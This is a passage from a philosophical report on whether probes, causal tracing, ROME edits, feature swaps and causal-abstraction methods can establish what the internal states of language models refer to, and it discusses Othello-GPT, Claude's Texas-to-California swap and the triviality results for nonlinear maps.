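Putnam had a better objection, in *Why There Isn't a Ready-Made World* (1982). When a pressure cooker explodes, people say the cause was a stuck valve rather than the lack of a hole in the side, although a hole would also have prevented the explosion. He argued that which factor counts as the cause depends on what people find normal or want to explain. If so, we cannot use "the cause" of a state to fix its referent without relying on the explainer's interests.

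A theory of reference has to single out one cause of a state as its referent. A causal theorist can reply that the full network of causes is objective even if our habit of singling one out is not, but this doesn't identify the referent. The string on the map has only two ends, whereas many causes lie between Paris and the model's state, so we still face the distality problem of determining which cause the state refers to.

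## Interventions: what changing an activation shows about its role

A probe can decode the latitude of Paris from activations that no later layer uses. To find out whether a state affects the network's output, researchers have to change the state and compare the outputs.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where a language model retrieves a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on an unfinished sentence like "The Space Needle is in the city of".

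1. In the first run nothing changes. The researchers store the activation vector for every token at every layer.
2. In the second run they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The right answer becomes much less likely. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
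3. In the third run they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector from the first run. The rest of the computation then continues as usual.

The effect of the restored vector is

P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

The researchers repeat the third run for each combination of token and layer, which gives a map of where restoring a vector helps most.

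Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in normal runs and 8.5 per cent in runs with noise. Restoring vectors just before the answer had large effects, as expected, but so did restoring vectors at the last token of the subject. Restoring one of these subject vectors at around the 15th layer raised the average to 15.0 per cent, recovering about a third of the probability lost to noise. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact raised it to 19.5 per cent, recovering about 60 per cent.

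They then froze the MLPs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring a vector in the lower layers now had much less effect, while restoring one in the higher layers still worked. They inferred that the MLPs in the middle layers take in something that identifies the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

Causal tracing is good evidence about how the model gets from the subject to the answer, but weaker evidence about what the states along the way refer to. The noise garbles the vectors for a name, so tracing compares runs in which the model has the name with runs in which it does not. A state that makes "Seattle" more likely could therefore stand for the tower, for the words "Space Needle" or for things to do with Seattle in general.

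In one of the traces, for example, the model completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, and its answer seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame". A state that stood for French titles, and not for her, could have led to the right city.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing a fact in the model. They treated W, a matrix in a middle-layer MLP, as a store that maps a "key" vector k, which identifies a subject, to a "value" vector Wk, which carries facts about that subject. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they needed a key for the tower and a new value for that key.

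For the key, k\*, they put the name "Eiffel Tower" after about 50 short random texts and averaged the resulting vectors at its last token. For the value, v\*, they searched for a vector that made the model predict "Rome" as the tower's location without much changing how it completed "Eiffel Tower is a". They then replaced W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the edit's effect on other subjects. Multiplying the edited matrix Ŵ by the old key k\* gives exactly the new value v\*. This method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

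The edited model, GPT-J, did more than repeat the new sentence. Asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, it described a train journey to Rome, and it placed the tower across from the Vatican. According to the project's website, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for two signs of knowledge as opposed to parroting. The change should carry over to new wordings and leave other facts alone. Across 2,000 test edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the old one on 99.1 per cent of reworded prompts, up from 18.6 per cent before the edit. On prompts about similar subjects, such as the Louvre, the true answer remained more likely in 78.9 per cent of cases, down from 83.0 per cent. Edits to the later attention layers made the model repeat the new sentence but did not carry over to other wordings.

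*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* also reports that the edit works in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* explores this limit and asks whether ROME edits a concept or only some tokens. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model produced text about the Colosseum when given a prompt about Rome that did not name the tower, and it still placed the tower in Paris when given a prompt about Paris. Another edit changed the model's output for the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, but the output was still French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

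The result was more complicated when the post's author edited "cheese" to make the model say that cheese comes from cow dung. The edit didn't affect "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it lowered the probability of "milk" for other cheeses, such as cheddar and feta. It seems to have changed whatever lay close to the key, which included more than the word "cheese" but not everything that counts as cheese. The author tried only a few examples, mostly on GPT-2, and warns that the results varied a good deal with the prompt.

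Despite these failures, the edited state may still be about the tower rather than the name "Eiffel Tower". Someone can learn that Mark Twain was born in Missouri without knowing where Samuel Clemens was born, although these are two names for one man. Their belief is tied to a name, but it is still about the man. The failures are evidence about content, because they show that the model retrieves the new fact only through certain words, but they don't settle what those words, or the states they produce, refer to.

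*Circuit-Diff* (2026) looked at which features become more or less important when the tower moves from Paris to Rome. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features for French history disappeared. One feature that appeared was most active on the word "in" just before "Rome", and it promoted tokens including "R". Such a feature might stand for the city or, equally, for the fact that the word "Rome" comes next.

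### Where tracing points and where editing works

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing should work best at that layer. Meng and colleagues found that this was true on average, since edits generalised best in the middle layers that tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues tested whether it was true for individual facts.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that people normally edit. At several layers, they compared each fact's tracing effect with how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of the new answer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual layer to edit, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only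 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer they tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. That is one reason for caution, but the conclusion also held for their other measures of success, including performance on reworded prompts. They also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer from a noisy name, which is the task closest to tracing. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation.

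They suggest this happens because each layer adds to a running sum, so a large enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Similarly, a council could send drivers to a different car park by putting up a new sign at any of several junctions, including those that had no sign before.

Hase and colleagues do not think this result refutes causal tracing. Tracing measures where the model carries information during a run, while editing measures which changes are enough to alter the answer. But the result does make the Eiffel Tower edit weak evidence that the edited layer held the model's knowledge of the tower. If a state is about the tower because changing it changes the model's answer about the tower's location, then states at nearly every layer are about the tower too.

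### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and capture their opponent's discs by trapping a line of them between two of their own. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of games written as lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. At its best, it made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained it on a set of games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, 99.98 per cent of its moves were still legal, so it could not simply have memorised games.

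Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how Li and colleagues trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square of the board was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this accuracy is not enough to show that Othello-GPT represents the board. A probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and learn the rules of Othello during its own training, in which case the probe would be working out the state of the board from the moves.

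Those probes had to be nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds if it sorts the squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

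m = c × t, and therefore c = m × t

If the network has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can read m directly but not c, because c is the product of m and t, which no weighted sum of the two can equal. The same m direction marks a black disc on one move and a white disc on the next.

Nanda and colleagues then intervened by adding a vector at each layer that flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This answers the worry about the probe, because a board that existed only in the probe's calculations could not have this effect. *Representation in large language models*, by Cameron Yetman, adds a complication from the same research. Late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it has computed the board, probably because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then. In 2025,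 Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that all learned similar features of the board.

The intervention rules out one simple alternative, that the state stands for the legality of some particular move. Which moves become legal after a flip depends on the discs around the square. At least these candidates remain:

- the colour of the disc on the square
- whether the disc belongs to the player about to move
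- a property of the list of moves, namely that these moves would leave such a disc on the square.

Interventions can't easily separate a disc's colour from its owner, because flipping the owner also flips the colour if it is still the same player's turn. The owner is easier to read from the activations. Preferring the owner interpretation for that reason relies on an appeal to simplicity, as did rejecting a shuffled map of France.

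The third candidate, a property of the list of moves, is harder to dismiss than the word "Paris" was. Passages about Paris, Texas separate the word from the French city, but no list of moves could separate the board from the corresponding property of the list, because the rules of Othello determine the board from the moves. There was never a physical board to refer to either, since the most accurate version of Othello-GPT learned from random computer-generated games. Some of Li and colleagues' edits produced boards that no legal game could reach, and the network's predictions mostly fitted those too. No list of legal moves has all the properties that such an edit implies, but each state concerns only one square and might still represent the moves as having one of those properties.

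### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Reaching the right answer, "Austin", seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But a model might also have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

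The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of features and traced which features influenced which. They found a group of Texas features on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin", along with features related to capitals. To test this account, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for other places also worked, including those for the Byzantine Empire, which led the model to answer "Constantinople". Some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others.

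The swap is more informative than an edit that only damages the answer, because the new features determine which new answer appears. The swap is strong evidence that the model takes the intermediate step, whether or not it also uses a direct association. The word "Texas" is not in the prompt, so the Texas features cannot just record that the word has occurred. But the swap is compatible with several accounts of what those features refer to.

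- **The US state.** The later features then find that state's capital.
- **The word "Texas".** The later features then find the city name that goes with that word and "capital".
- **Text about Texas.** The later features then find which capital such text usually mentions.
- **A cluster of Texan associations.** Austin is then the capital with the strongest links to the cluster.

A person could do what the second account describes. Suppose a clerk who knows no English has two lists. One pairs "Dallas" with "Texas" and "Oakland" with "California", and the other pairs "Texas" with "Austin" and "California" with "Sacramento". Given "Dallas", the clerk copies "Texas" onto a slip of paper, looks it up in the second list and answers "Austin". If someone replaces the slip with one that reads "California", the clerk answers "Sacramento". The experiment would have the same result, even though the clerk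 has never heard of Texas or California.

The slip arguably still refers to Texas, because the people who drew up the lists used the word to refer to it. That reference would come from the history of the lists, which the swap did not test.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through Anthropic's earlier model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the feature stands for the bridge's English name.

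The researchers then held the feature at ten times its maximum value while the model answered questions. The model brought up the bridge where it normally would not, and described itself as the bridge. When they did the same with a feature for brain sciences and asked for the most interesting science, the model answered "neuroscience" instead of "physics".

The amplification itself tells us less about content than the swap did. It shows that the feature pushes the output towards a subject, and a state could do this if it referred to any of the following:

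- the bridge
- descriptions and pictures of the bridge
- the bridge as the topic of the present conversation
- the act of mentioning the bridge.

The last of these is a different kind of content. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while an intention is supposed to change the world to fit it. If the feature describes the model as the bridge, it is false, but if it amounts to an instruction to mention the bridge, it is neither true nor false, and the model carried it out. Yetman restricts his account of representation to belief-like states, but amplifying a feature does not show which kind it is. Amplifying a feature to ten times its normal maximum might also produce effects that do not reflect its usual role.

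### Harding's and Yetman's criteria

By Harding's three criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property Z in a given task when it carries information about Z, the network uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern could misrepresent Z. Researchers can test for the information with a probe and for its use with an intervention.

An intervention on one property may disturb another that the same activations carry, so Harding adds a control. Suppose that Z is the property of being about the French capital and Y is the property of containing the word "Paris". Researchers train a probe for each property, alter the information about Z, and check whether the probe for Y still makes the same predictions. If it does, any change in the model's answers is more likely to be due to Z. If the probe's predictions change, Z and Y may have the same vehicle.

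This control helps when researchers have thought of Y and have passages in which Y and Z differ. It cannot help them decide between the city and text about the city, because they would label the passages identically in both cases and get identical probes.

The misrepresentation criterion does not narrow content much further. It excludes a state that stands for "whatever activates this state", since such a state could never be wrong. But a state can be wrong whether it stands for the word "Paris" or for the city, so both candidates pass. The criterion requires that error be possible but does not determine which activations are errors.

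Yetman's account has four conditions. A system's state R represents z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The conditions are together sufficient, and he does not claim that they are necessary. The first requires only that the mutual information be greater than zero, that is

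I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R given z) > 0

where H measures uncertainty. Nearly everything carries a little information about nearly everything else, so the other conditions have to do most of the work.

Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the factory that printed it. Its owner uses it to get around Toronto and does nothing that relates to the ink, so by the fourth condition it represents the streets and not the ink. Similarly, if the Golden Gate Bridge feature were more active on long passages, but the model did nothing that depended on their length, the feature would not represent length.

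The account is less helpful when one piece of behaviour relates to several candidates. A language model that answers "Sacramento" has both named the capital of California and produced the word that usually follows certain other words. To apply the third condition, researchers must first decide whether to describe the behaviour as related to a place or to a word. If they allow both descriptions, the California features may represent both the place and the word, because more than one candidate can meet sufficient conditions at once.

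Yetman set out to show that language models have representations at all, and he says he is neutral on whether they represent text or the wider world, so this isn't really an objection to him. He points out that cells in the visual cortex respond most directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects. A state can therefore correlate with something nearby and still represent something further away. But we already know that people use vision to deal with objects, and we have no agreed counterpart to that knowledge for a text-only model.

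Harding and Yetman also disagree about error. Harding keeps the third criterion partly because she wants accurate representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and that a map that is right only about the motorways will serve a driver who stays on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes. It still requires that the model use the representation, but notes that this is hard to check when nobody knows the model's overall algorithm.

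### The case for fixing content by effects

This report has so far treated a state's effects as evidence of its content, but some philosophers give them a larger role. Goldstein and Levinstein note that Jerry Fodor, in 1975, required genuine representations to have causal powers. A stronger view is that a state's effects give it its content. If that is right, interventions on Othello-GPT or Claude measure the facts that make up content, and it would be a mistake to ask for anything beyond those facts.

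The most precise version of this view is success semantics, which holds that the content of a belief is roughly the condition under which the actions it causes would succeed. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who suggested in 1927 that if a chicken avoids a kind of caterpillar because of earlier unpleasant experiences, we can say what it believes by asking when avoiding those caterpillars would be useful.

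This account fits Othello-GPT well. The state for a square leads to moves that are legal only if that square holds the right player's disc, so its content concerns the disc. The account may also solve the distality problem, which theories that looked only at causes could not. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston tomorrow. A language model that answers "Austin" today would still do so, and its training text would be the same, but the answer would be wrong, so its success depends on Texas and not on the text.

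Success is difficult to define. After the move, "Austin" would fail if success means telling the truth, but it would still succeed if success means predicting the next word of text like the training text. On the second standard, the condition would concern text after all. The activations and everything they cause inside the model are the same on either standard. A defender could take the standard from what training rewarded, but that is a fact about the model's history rather than its present effects. Yetman's upside-down map is a further problem because it has the same content whether its owner succeeds or fails.

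A defender can also follow the effects out of the model. Someone who reads the answer "Austin" may book a flight to the city itself, and a model with access to a booking website could book it for them. Gilbert Harman called causal roles that reach into the world like this "long-armed", and they connect the internal state with Austin much more firmly than anything inside the network does. But the connection depends on people who already use "Austin" as the name of that city, and on a booking system they built to follow the same usage. If a different group used the word for another city, the same activations would lead to a flight there.

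## Why successful interventions can support more than one interpretation

When researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California features, the new answer was good evidence that the model had taken an intermediate step. The theory of causal abstraction specifies what a swap has to show before researchers can conclude that a network runs a particular algorithm. In 2025 several groups found that a single network can meet this standard for many different algorithms. Separately, someone who knew exactly which algorithm a network runs might still not know what the algorithm's variables stand for.

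### Swapping a sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an imaginary network that adds three digits, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network does this in two steps, as a person might, first computing the sum S = x + y and then adding z.

Suppose researchers think that the activations at some location L hold S. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and store the activations at L. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the activations at L with the stored ones, and let the computation finish. Without the swap, the answer would be 6. If L holds S, the answer will now be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention.

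That pair of inputs would be a poor test on its own, because rival hypotheses predict the same result. Each digit of (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the matching digit of (1, 2, 3), so substituting any two of them adds 6. A less regular input, such as (4, 7, 9), distinguishes the hypotheses.

| What L holds | Answer after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after a swap from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 |
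| y + z | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | 1 + 7 + 9 = 17 |
| x + z | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 | 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 |

Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which means a million swaps for three digits. If it does, and a similar test succeeds for z, the two-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match each of the model's variables to a separate part of the network, so that changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. For larger tasks, researchers usually try a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

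*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests the example experimentally on a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. It compares five hypotheses about which numbers the model has added by a given layer: none, one of the three possible pairs, or all three.

### Sums that are spread over many units

In a trained network, a variable seldom has units of its own. Researchers therefore use distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace (a set of directions) that plays the part of the variable. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the swap as

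h_new = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h is the activation vector in the run that the researchers are altering, h′ is the vector from the other run, and the columns of R span the subspace. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts R until the answers match the hypothesis as closely as possible. So the method finds the place where the hypothesis does best.

Swaps can match an algorithm's predictions even if the network never takes one of the algorithm's steps. Suppose a network stores three digits as separate numbers, h = (x, y, z), and adds them all at once, while a two-step algorithm adds x and y first, then z. Let R be the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, and replace the component of (1, 2, 3) along R with that of (4, 6, 9). The first two digits add up to 3 in the original input and 10 in the other, and the swap divides the difference of 7 equally between x and y. The new vector is (4.5, 5.5, 3),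 so the network answers 13. The two-step algorithm also predicts 13, since 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, and the two agree for every other pair of inputs. But swaps along (0, 1, 1)/√2 match an algorithm that adds y and z first just as perfectly, and swaps along (1, 0, 1)/√2 do the same for one that adds x and z first.

One could reasonably say that this network has a state for each of the three sums, since each direction carries a sum and affects the answer. On that view, however, a perfect score does not show that the network adds the first two digits before adding the third.

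### Allowing any map at all

The directions in that example are linear, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may recode a layer's activations in any way they like, provided that the recoding is reversible. They proved that one can then match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task, on five assumptions:

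1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activation at that layer would produce that output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

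Roughly, the proof works because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. By the second assumption, an activation determines exactly what the input was, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap. By the third assumption, some activation always makes the network produce that output, and the map can select it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

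The fifth assumption limits the theorem to networks and algorithms that give the same answers. People sometimes summarise the result as "any network can be matched to any algorithm", which is therefore too strong. For example, the theorem doesn't imply that a network that adds numbers is sorting lists.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence mentions Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something away, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers took Pythia language models with random parameters, which cannot do this task, and trained nonlinear maps between the models and the algorithm. These maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Linear maps came close to that only for fully trained models.

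In another task, researchers using linear maps could find the algorithm's variables in the early layers of a small network but did much worse in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, they found the variables almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network stores a variable would therefore depend on the type of map used.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information. Every algorithm for the task passes the test if researchers can use any map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Allowing only linear maps may cause them to miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly.

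### Counting the explanations of a small network

Even simple maps can leave many explanations to choose from. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether A is true without B or B is true without A.

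The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating one or the other in the network, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the units as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

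Many of these explanations agree about the algorithm and differ only about where the network implements it, and that difference matters less for what the network's states represent. But both algorithms passed despite having different intermediate variables. In a larger set of networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match of the first kind, and none had exactly one interpretation of the second kind.

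The median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. It fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, though with no clear further drop beyond four functions. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same units for a huge range of tasks, allow fewer explanations than their size would suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but they think anyone who believes this should explain why.

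### Swaps that create unusual states

A swap can also succeed by making the network do something it never normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing a subspace can activate a "dormant parallel pathway". The output then changes as predicted, even though the subspace seems to carry the feature only through activity that doesn't affect the output.

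In a simplified case, suppose three numbers inside a network matter.

- w is 1 for passages about Paris and −1 for passages about Rome, and it affects the answer.
- u always equals w, but no later part of the network reads it.
- d could affect the answer, but it is 0 in every normal run.

The output is w + 2d, and the model names France if this is positive and Italy if it is negative. Suppose researchers swap the value along the direction halfway between u and d from a Rome passage into a Paris passage. The two runs differ by 2 in u and not at all in d, so the swap subtracts 1 from both u and d. The output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, the normal output for Rome. The swap changes the answer only through d, which never carries the city, while u carries the city but has no effect on the output. The researchers would naturally conclude that the direction they swapped along carries the city.

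Makelov and colleagues explored what further evidence would show that a subspace is the right one, and did not conclude that researchers should stop patching subspaces. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and his co-authors argued, among other things, that the explanations found by distributed alignment search still allow researchers to predict and control the network. This is a good answer for someone who wants control, since the swap in the example reliably turns France into Italy, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to know which state represents the city when nobody is intervening.

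In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that interventions can easily push activations outside their natural range. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three common methods on real networks (adding a mean difference, using a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search). With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

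Whether this matters depends on what the researchers claim. Grant and colleagues consider a change harmless to a later computation if it does not affect the result. The adder that stores three separate digits is a similar case. The digits 4.5 and 5.5 never occur for any input, but they give the right total because the network adds whatever is there. If a later layer looked up each digit in a table, there would be no entry for 4.5, and the result could be anything. The changes that Grant and colleagues call pernicious activate hidden pathways, which may make a false hypothesis look right or alter behaviour that the experiment does not measure.

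They reduced the problem by adding a term to the alignment map's training that favors altered activations that are close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this made the altered activations more natural without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. They present it as an initial step toward a solution.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Many researchers respond to the triviality result by allowing only linear maps. Some evidence supports this restriction. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the linear maps improved at about the time the model learned the task, whereas the nonlinear maps did equally well before it had learned anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But Sutter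 and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the preference for linear maps, and these maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they can also learn part of the task. The adder that accepts three different orders also shows that linear maps don't guarantee a unique algorithm.

A better test is whether the match holds for new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. A map that had captured how the model tracks names should have been accurate on new ones too.

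Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, after a suitable recoding of the system's variables. They are inclined to think this condition is also sufficient, even though they accept the theorem. On their view, a causal explanation tells us how to control a system, and the theorem shows that we can always find the necessary controls. However, a gerrymandered map can't be used to predict what the system will do next.

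They illustrate this with a child who is shown two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching pictures or both contain different ones. If the child solves this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows, once she can tell up from down. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness only within a narrow range. They argue that an algorithm will predict new cases only if its vehicles are native to the way the system works. As evidence that an algorithm can predict new cases in language models, they cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to predict how models would handle variations on a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

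Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to name it. They compare the networks' activations across many variants of each network. They tested this on hard-coded networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting networks averaged a similarity of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the duplicate-finding networks. If the method works on large models, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one.

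Joshi and colleagues recommend matching each claim to the right kind of evidence. They use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

- An observation might be that a probe can predict refusal from certain activations.
- An intervention might change those activations and alter how often the model refuses. This shows an effect on the prompts that the researchers tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that it would work against a new type of attack.
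- A counterfactual claim concerns one particular case. For example, it might state what change would have made the model refuse a prompt that it in fact answered.

They argue that evidence of one kind does not support claims further down this list, and that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify without controlled data. Researchers can always rerun the same prompt with a different activation, but verifying a claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" requires knowing which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm and changes nothing else.

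### Apples and coins

Suppose researchers solve all these problems for the adder. The swaps work for every pair of inputs, the activations stay within their natural range, and the match holds in new cases. The network computes x + y at L and then adds z.

A greengrocer uses the network to count the apples in three boxes, and a museum uses an exact copy to count the coins in three drawers. When the internal variable L holds 9, it stands for nine apples in the first two boxes in the greengrocer's copy, and for nine coins in the first two drawers in the museum's. Every swap has the same result in both copies, and if L had held a different value, they would still have given the same answer as each other. So the researchers have identified the network's algorithm, but not what its variables refer to.

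The causal facts don't settle which number L refers to, even if apples and coins matter only to the users. Suppose a third user reads each numeral n as 2ⁿ. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 then stand for 2, 4 and 8, and the answer 6 stands for their product, 64. When L holds 9, it stands for 512, and after the swap the answer 12 stands for 512 × 8 = 4,096, so for this user the machine multiplies. This interpretation doesn't need the contrived relations that Putnam's permuted interpretations did, since slide rules multiplied numbers by adding lengths in the same way. Even calling the algorithm "addition" assumes something about what the numerals stand for.

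Feucht and colleagues found a mechanism in a real model that resembles the shared adder, although they do not draw the comparison. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February, rather than moving around the circle in which its states for the months are arranged. It uses the same 28 units in one layer to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

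The main evidence came from swapping internal states between prompts. When the researchers copied the relevant state from a question about months into a plain sum, the model tended to give the total as a number. States copied from two questions with the answer "March" produced different numbers if the totals were 3 and 15, which would not happen if the state recorded only a position on a circle of twelve months. The swaps produced the expected number more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. In the other direction, copying the state from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February".

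These results do much to identify the algorithm, but less to establish whether the state for 14 refers to the number fourteen, the numeral "14" or the fourteenth month counting from January. Because the model uses one state for several tasks, the state is less likely to always refer to a month. But the shared adder does the same job for apples and coins, even though its content differs between the two users. Harding's criteria allow for this because they specify what a state represents in a given task.

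Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation to intermediate variables, but they explicitly assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. Their account explains how intermediate variables get content from the inputs and outputs, and leaves aside how the inputs and outputs get theirs. For example, if two inputs represent faces, a variable that depends on whether those inputs match represents whether the faces have the same expression. Similarly, if x and y represent the apples in two boxes, S represents the apples in both.

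Extending the causal model to include the environment narrows down what x refers to, but doesn't settle it. If a camera counts the apples, adding an apple changes x, while adding a coin to a distant drawer does not. This causal difference between the greengrocer and the museum rules out the coins. But altering the camera's image to show another apple would change x in the same way as adding a real one, so the distality problem of whether x refers to the apples or to their image remains.

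A language model's inputs and outputs are tokens. If the token "Texas" already refers to the US state, a variable that connects "Dallas" with "Austin" may inherit its reference from the tokens, but if the tokens are only strings, the variable inherits only a role in relating strings to one another. No swap of the variable's value can show which account is right, so the choice has to rest on facts about where the tokens came from or how people use them.

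## Training history: where a model's words come from and what its states were selected to do

A clerk who has never heard of Texas can copy the word "Texas" from a list, and the copy arguably still refers to Texas, because the people who wrote the list used the word that way. Causal-historical theories of reference explain what a word refers to in this way, by tracing it back through earlier uses to its origin. Teleosemantics also relies on history, but it applies to internal states as well as words, and explains their content by what evolution, learning or training selected them to do. If either approach is right, someone could know exactly how a finished model works and still not know what the internal state labelled "Paris" refers to.

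### Baptisms and borrowed names

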